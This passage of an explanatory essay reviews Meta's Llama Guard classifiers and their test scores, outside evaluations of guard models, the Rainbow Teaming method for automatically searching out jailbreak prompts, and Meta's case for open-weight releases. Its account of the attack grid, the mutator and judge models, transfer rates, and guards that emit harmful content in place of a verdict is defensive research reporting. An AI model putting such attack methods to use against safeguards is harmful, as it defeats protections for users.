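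Meta also made the training harder by having the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 rewrite the policy in existing examples so that the correct label flipped. The text stayed the same, so Llama Guard 2 had to use a category's description as well as whether it was on the list. On Meta's new test set, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.915, compared with 0.665 for the original. Meta attributes the original's low score to categories it hadn't been trained on. Llama Guard 2 missed 4.2% of responses involving violent crimes, but 26.7% of those involving child exploitation and 27.7% of those involving self-harm.

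Llama Guard 3 came out with Llama 3.1 later in 2024. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* card lists 14 categories, including elections, defamation and a new one for abuse of code interpreters, which let an assistant run programs. Meta still warns that some categories need facts the model may not have. This version covers eight languages. Its F1 score on Meta's tests was 0.939 for English responses and ranged from 0.834 (Thai) to 0.943 (French) for the other languages. It was less reliable with search tools, wrongly flagging 17.4% of safe items. Meta also released a 1-billion-parameter version for small devices and an 11-billion-parameter version that could check a single image along with the text.

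In April 2025 Meta released Llama Guard 4, a single 12-billion-parameter model that handles both text and images and accepts several images at once. Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout. Each of Scout's "mixture-of-experts" layers has sixteen subnetworks that handle only some of the tokens and a shared one that handles all of them. Meta kept only the shared one and fine-tuned the smaller model for classification. The results in the model card, which Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reproduces, are weak. The model caught 69% of unsafe English responses and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. It caught only 43% of unsafe responses in the seven other languages, and 41% when the prompt contained a single image. On its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama Guard 4, Meta tells developers to use English for any text that accompanies an image.

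Each new version did better overall than the one before on Meta's own tests, but Meta changed the tests each time. Llama Guard 2's F1 score was 0.915 in its own card and 0.877 in the card for version 3. Version 3 scored 0.939 in its own card, but the figures in the card for version 4 imply that version 3 scored about 0.53 on the newer English test. That test weights every category equally, so rare harms count as much as common ones. Readers can therefore compare versions within one test, but they can't tell from the cards how far the series has improved since 2023. Meta also left rival models out of the last card, saying that they follow different policies. The original paper had compared models even though their policies differed.

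Developers can use Llama Guard 4 to check prompts, responses or both. Checking prompts stops harmful requests early, while checking responses gives the chat model a chance to answer a harmful request safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts reduced violations more than checking responses did, but it also increased refusals more.

### Tests by others

Newer safeguard models have scored well above Llama Guard in tests outside Meta. In *RealGuard* (2026), which proposes a competing guard, Llama Guard 4 did no better than Llama Guard 3 on responses, with a weighted F1 score of 64.4% against 65.1%. Qwen3Guard-8B, part of a family of guards that Alibaba's Qwen team announced in September 2025 (Qwen, 2025), scored 81.3%. The difference is mostly in recall. Llama Guard 4 caught 52.5% of harmful responses, while the smaller Qwen3Guard-4B caught 82.4%.

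Another competitor's paper, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), reports an average F1 score on responses of 80.9% for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 83.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The OpenAI model's score depends partly on the policy that testers provide, because the model comes with no default policy, as *AprielGuard* (2025) notes.

Part of Llama Guard's deficit probably comes from differences in policy, since public test sets define harm in their own ways, some more strictly than Meta does. On one of these, BeaverTails, Llama Guard 2's F1 score rose from 0.736 to 0.852 after Meta trained it on the set's examples, though its false positive rate also rose, from 5.9% to 10.1%. For a developer whose rules resemble Meta's, Llama Guard's deficit would be smaller than the benchmark scores suggest.

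Llama Guard's worst result comes from Young (2025), *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, a university study that tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly, and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, classified 82.8% correctly. The Llama Guard models (two sizes of version 3 and a community version of the original) passed 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones.

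That detection rate is hard to reconcile with other results, such as the *RealGuard* tests, in which Llama Guard 3 caught 63.4% of harmful requests. Of the 935 prompts that Young counted as harmful, 700 came from collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules. Llama Guard is trained to detect harmful content, and Meta offers a separate model, Prompt Guard, for detecting jailbreaks. Young's figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Llama Guard misses plainly harmful requests, but it is a good reason not to rely on Llama Guard alone against jailbreaks.

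Young also found that the leading models did much worse on unfamiliar prompts. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from published datasets and 33.8% on 145 new ones. Young suspects that published test prompts had leaked into the training data. Many of the new prompts also presented a harmful request as business or research, so some of the drop may be because they were harder. Either way, public benchmarks probably overstate how well Qwen3Guard would do in use. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had a gap of only 6.5 points, but it was one of two guards that sometimes produced harmful content instead of a verdict. This is close to the risk that Inan and colleagues had described for a classifier built from a language model.

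False alarms look like a smaller problem. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.83%), including 22 of the 1,000 designed to provoke needless refusals. Two other detectors, JBShield and GradSafe, rejected one and three of the 1,805, but let more attacks through. Llama Guard's more common error is letting harmful text pass, unlike Llama 2-Chat, which had drawn criticism for refusing harmless requests. Its false alarm rate can still be higher on harder material, and Meta itself reported 11% for version 4.

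Llama Guard remains weak in languages other than English. Meta's own 43% recall figure and the manual review by Singhania and colleagues both point to missed violations. In *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, Pakzad (2026) argues that developers should test guards separately for each language and setting.

### Copies and newer designs

*Defensive M2S* (2026) credits Llama Guard with pioneering the use of fine-tuned language models to check both inputs and outputs. Other developers soon built similar classifiers. Google built ShieldGemma from its Gemma 2 models and reported an AUPRC 10.8% higher than Llama Guard's. WildGuard also detects whether a response is a refusal. NVIDIA's guard is the closest to the original. According to NVIDIA's *Model Overview*, it is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with a list of unsafe categories in its prompt.

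Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", to safe and unsafe, which lets developers decide how to treat borderline cases (*GuardReasoner-Omni*, 2026). Its scores above come from a strict mode that counts controversial text as unsafe. *TRACE* (2026) lists 1.19 million training examples for Qwen3Guard, 86,759 for WildGuard and 13,997 for the original Llama Guard. The larger training sets may account for some of the gap in accuracy, although the newer guards also started from newer base models.

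Sources disagree about whether Llama Guard can take a custom policy, which was one of its main selling points. *TRACE* marks every version as lacking support for user-defined categories, but Meta's documentation explains how to rewrite the categories in the prompt. Both may be partly right, since a model can accept a new list without following it well. One user on Hugging Face, which hosts the model, reported poor outputs from Llama Guard 2 with custom categories, while the gain of 0.010 in the original paper is weak evidence that custom categories work.

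Newer models rely more on the developer's policy. gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about the policy it receives and can explain its verdict. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, from August 2026, criticises guards that build a fixed taxonomy into their parameters. With Shieldstral, a developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, and the score comes from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", much as Llama Guard's score comes from its first token. Mistral trained Shieldstral on pairs of similar policies, with texts rewritten to violate one policy but not the other. Llama Guard 2's training had instead kept the text and changed the policy.

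Other researchers have moved away from a separate classifier. *PGuard* (2026) is one of a group of methods that check the chat model's own internal activity for signs of harm, whereas Llama Guard needs a second model to process the whole conversation.

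## Rainbow Teaming and Meta's case for open-weight safety, 2024 to 2026

The last of Mao's five papers on Llama was again about automated attacks. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) tried to find adversarial prompts that were varied as well as effective, since automated attackers tend to reuse the same few tricks.

### Searching a grid of attacks

Rainbow Teaming is a form of quality-diversity search. Most optimisation methods look for the single best solution, whereas a quality-diversity search looks for the best solution of each kind. If d(x) describes the features of a solution x and f(x) measures its quality, the aim is to find, for every combination of features z,

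$$x^*_z = \arg\max_{x \,:\, d(x) = z} f(x)$$

Rainbow Teaming sorts prompts into a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. The risk categories, which extend Llama Guard's taxonomy, include criminal planning and self-harm, and the attack styles include role play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

A language model writes the starting prompts, so the method needs no existing collection of attacks. Each step of the search then goes as follows:

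1. The program picks a prompt from the grid at random and chooses a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompt works poorly.
2. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the "mutator", rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category and then its attack style.
3. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original prompt, which happens about 24% of the time.
4. The target model answers the new prompt.
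5. A second 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the judge, compares this answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the cell. It does so several times with the order swapped, and the majority vote decides which answer is more unsafe. The prompt behind that answer keeps the cell.

The main idea is that prompts can move between cells. A trick that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another. The search did worse when the team wrote every prompt from scratch or changed prompts only within their own cells. The team also used the method to find trivia questions that a model answers wrongly, where building on earlier questions filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% when starting from scratch.

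The judge compares answers instead of scoring them because a fixed scale has a maximum, and a prompt that reached it could never be replaced. Samvelyan and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that language models agree with people more often when comparing two answers than when grading one. Unlike MART, the method does not train the attacker. It needs only the target's answers, so it also works on models whose parameters are private.

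### What the search found

After 2,000 steps, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts in the grid successful against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, and the same share against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3-Instruct. The rate was 98% for Mistral 7B and for Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama 2. Larger versions of Llama 2-Chat were little more resistant, and attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time at every size.

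The grid keeps only the best prompt found for each cell. These rates therefore mean that a persistent automated search found a weakness in almost every combination of topic and style the team had listed, not that nine in ten attempts succeed. Without the similarity filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike because the search reused a few strong ones across many cells. The success rate alone is thus a poor measure of how many different weaknesses a model has.

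The team also tested the prompts on models other than their original targets, where they were about half as successful on average. Prompts found against Llama 3 worked 66% of the time on GPT-4o, OpenAI's closed model, while those found against Mistral 7B worked 12% of the time on GPT-4o and 1% on Llama 2-Chat. Prompts that worked on a well-defended model mostly worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that open and closed models do not differ significantly in this respect, but they tested only one closed model, which is limited evidence for that claim.

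### How the judge changes the count

In another experiment, the team wrote 1,000 prompts aimed at the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, a public test set. They sampled four answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if any answer was harmful. JailbreakBench's own classifier found eight successful prompts, covering seven behaviours, while Llama Guard found 66, covering 41.

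Either way, the rate is far below 92%, probably because these prompts had to draw out one particular harmful behaviour, while in the main experiment GPT-4 only had to judge the answer unsafe in some way. Rainbow Teaming still beat PAIR, an earlier method that refines attacks on one request at a time, under both classifiers. With the same model writing the attacks, PAIR succeeded once by JailbreakBench's count and 14 times by Llama Guard's. The ranking of the two methods is therefore more reliable than either classifier's count.

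To check the automatic judges, the team compared their verdicts with those of human raters on 100 prompt-response pairs. Human raters agreed with each other 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time, and with Llama Guard 78% of the time. This supports using either model in place of human raters on that kind of material. But small differences between attack success rates mean little, because the human raters themselves disagreed on about one pair in six.

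The measured success rate also depended on the judge in cybersecurity. The team searched for prompts that would make models write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. CyberSecEval, an automatic test, counted every prompt in the final grids as successful, while human experts judged 80% to 94% successful, depending on the model.

### Patching known attacks

The team then used the prompts as training data. They ran the search 15 times against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, which gave 1,500 prompts, and had the largest Llama 2-Chat write safe refusals to 1,200 of them. They fine-tuned the smaller model on these prompts and refusals and kept the other 300 prompts for testing.

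| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success of held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success of held-out prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success of a new search against the model | 92% | 39% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 41.2% | 40.5% |

The difference between 0.3% and 39% is the paper's most useful result. The held-out prompts were not in the training data, but they came from the same kind of search, with the same categories, against the same version of the model. Training on 1,200 such prompts taught the model to refuse similar ones. A new search could adapt to the changed model and find prompts that still worked, as a real attacker would. Developers who test a patched model only on attacks similar to those they patched will therefore greatly overestimate its safety.

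The patch still cut the success rate of a fresh search by more than half. It also reduced PAIR's success rate from 14% to zero, so the benefit extended beyond Rainbow Teaming's own prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues ran only one round of search and training. They expect further rounds to help more, but MART's results suggest diminishing returns.

The model appears to have lost little of its ordinary usefulness, as its score from the Llama 2 helpfulness reward model fell from 0.518 to 0.513. But every training example was a refusal, and neither this score nor the two capability tests measure needless refusals, the main complaint about Llama 2-Chat.

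Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. Someone has to choose the categories in advance, so the search cannot find a type of risk or attack missing from the grid. The search also takes a lot of computing, since 2,000 steps require about 4,000 rewrites by a 70-billion-parameter model, plus the target's answers and several comparisons by another large model for each candidate.

### Llama 3 and later methods

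Rainbow Teaming helped Meta evaluate and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models, according to Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024). Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 also lists it among several ways of generating adversarial training examples. Neither source gives a figure for how much it contributed. Llama 3-Instruct 8B was no harder for the search to break than Llama 2-Chat, so this test did not show any benefit to the newer model.

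Later methods kept the grid but changed how they fill it. RainbowPlus, from 2025, stores several prompts in each cell and assesses many candidates at once, so a single search yields far more attacks. Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, also from 2025, trains several attacker models to specialise in different styles and risks, combining Rainbow Teaming's variety with MART's trained attacker. Both make the search more productive, but people still have to decide which kinds of variety matter.

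### Meta's case for safeguards around the model

If a new search can still break a patched model, a product built on that model needs other protection. Meta has advised product developers on this since Llama 2. Its responsible use guide tells them to fine-tune the model for their purpose, filter its inputs and outputs, and test the whole product. Meta reasons that a model's developer cannot foresee every use, while the company that builds a product knows its own users and rules.

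In December 2023 Meta brought its free safety tools together under the name Purple Llama, starting with Llama Guard and CyberSecEval. In security work, "purple" teams combine red teaming with defence. The Llama 3 paper follows the same approach. It gives safety results for the model with and without Llama Guard 3, and reports that the filter also causes more refusals of harmless prompts.

Since then Meta has extended the tools to AI agents, which can read documents, run code and act for a user. LlamaFirewall, released in 2025, combines a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, a check on whether an agent's reasoning has drifted from what the user asked for, and a scanner for insecure code. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, limits what an agent can access and do instead of relying on a classifier to recognise attacks. In a single session, an agent should have no more than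 two of three things: input from untrusted sources, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. If it needs all three, a person should supervise it.

Mao's papers support only part of this case. The Llama Guard paper argues that developers need a classifier they can adapt, and MART and Rainbow Teaming show that training reduces unsafe answers but does not eliminate them. None of the three argues that these measures make it safe to publish a model's parameters. Of the five papers, only Llama 2 argues for open release, saying that it spreads expertise and lets more people examine the models. Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the broader argument.

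### Where the case stops

Meta's advice is sound for a company that wants a safe product, because the company has a reason to install the filters, can monitor what happens and can correct the filters when they fail. The approach remains sound even though Llama Guard's accuracy limits the protection.

Someone who downloads the model to misuse it can ignore this advice and leave the classifier out. The only safeguard that comes with the weights is the model's training, and researchers have found that further fine-tuning can weaken trained-in refusals. Safeguards around a model therefore reduce accidents and casual misuse of products, but a developer cannot rely on them when deciding whether to release the weights.

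Meta gave its latest large open-weight model extra safety training because it considers open weights a special case, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta says the results show strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured. Outsiders also need to know how well the safeguards hold up when the model is modified, since that is one of its advertised uses. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the day of release. Legitimate developers need those tools, but there is no way to provide them to legitimate developers alone.

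### The replies

One reply is that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. This is the right comparison, and the program-length measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues is one way to make it in principle. The argument is strongest when equally capable weights are already public. It can't justify releasing a model more capable than any open one, and if every developer uses the previous release as the baseline, the baseline keeps rising without anyone assessing the total risk.

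Zuckerberg has argued that openness makes AI safer. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes his earlier statement that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power "will be able to check bad actors with less compute." In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he similarly calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" and warns against concentrating superintelligence in a few institutions. The argument depends on whether defenders can turn extra computing power into protection. In cybersecurity they often can, by finding and fixing flaws before attackers exploit them. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, where defenders also need vaccines, hospitals and time.

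Another reply is that open weights allow outside scrutiny. Meta describes its open releases as "part of how safety work advances across the field", and research on the Llama models supports this. Qi and colleagues could not have done their study of shallow safety training without Llama 2-Chat's weights. Rainbow Teaming's fine-tuning experiment also needed the weights, though its search did not. But much of this research used small models well behind the frontier, so it supports releasing some models more than it supports releasing the strongest.

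Meta's final argument is that it assesses risk before releasing a model. Under its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta sorted models by their risk of catastrophic outcomes. If a model would significantly help bring about such an outcome, Meta would reduce the risk before release. If the model would "uniquely enable" the outcome and Meta could not prevent that, it would stop development. The "uniquely" condition is a high bar and reflects the marginal-risk argument. Meta's listed measures for reducing risk included fine-tuning, filtering for misuse, blocking by location and staged release. Meta can filter for misuse and block by location when it runs the model itself, but not when someone runs a downloaded copy.

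*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* describes Meta's April 2026 update to the policy. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* now concentrates on chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta reports that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release. It published detailed results in the model card on release day but promised the full evaluation report for later, when the weights could no longer be withdrawn.

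So far Meta has set the thresholds and judged its own models against them. That may change, because Zuckerberg has said that an independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether releases meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The EU's AI Act also applies some outside pressure. It exempts open-source models from certain duties, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover frontier models.

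### What Meta releases now

Meta no longer routinely publishes the weights of its strongest models. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", but by July 2025 Meta's position was that it had to be careful about what it opened, Fortune (2025) reported. In August 2026 the company partly reversed course. It released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised those of the larger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune (2026). eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* described this as a return to the old strategy.

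Meta has only partly returned to open weights. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not tell Constantin's publication whether it would release the weights. On 12 October it introduced its most capable models, the Muse Wonder series, which are available through the company's own API and its coding product, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, and can run on two high-end desktop computers. Meta now keeps its best models on its own servers, where it can filter and monitor their use, and releases the weights of older or smaller ones.

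The protection such a delay gives depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same benchmark score as each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, by then Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete.

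These figures measure general ability, not the ability to cause harm, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Still, they suggest that capabilities closed developers now guard with filters and monitoring will be available without those safeguards within about three to six months. For American open-weight models, the marginal-risk argument is currently fairly strong because stronger Chinese weights are already public. Meta once held the leading position itself. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed models when it was released in 2024, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release.
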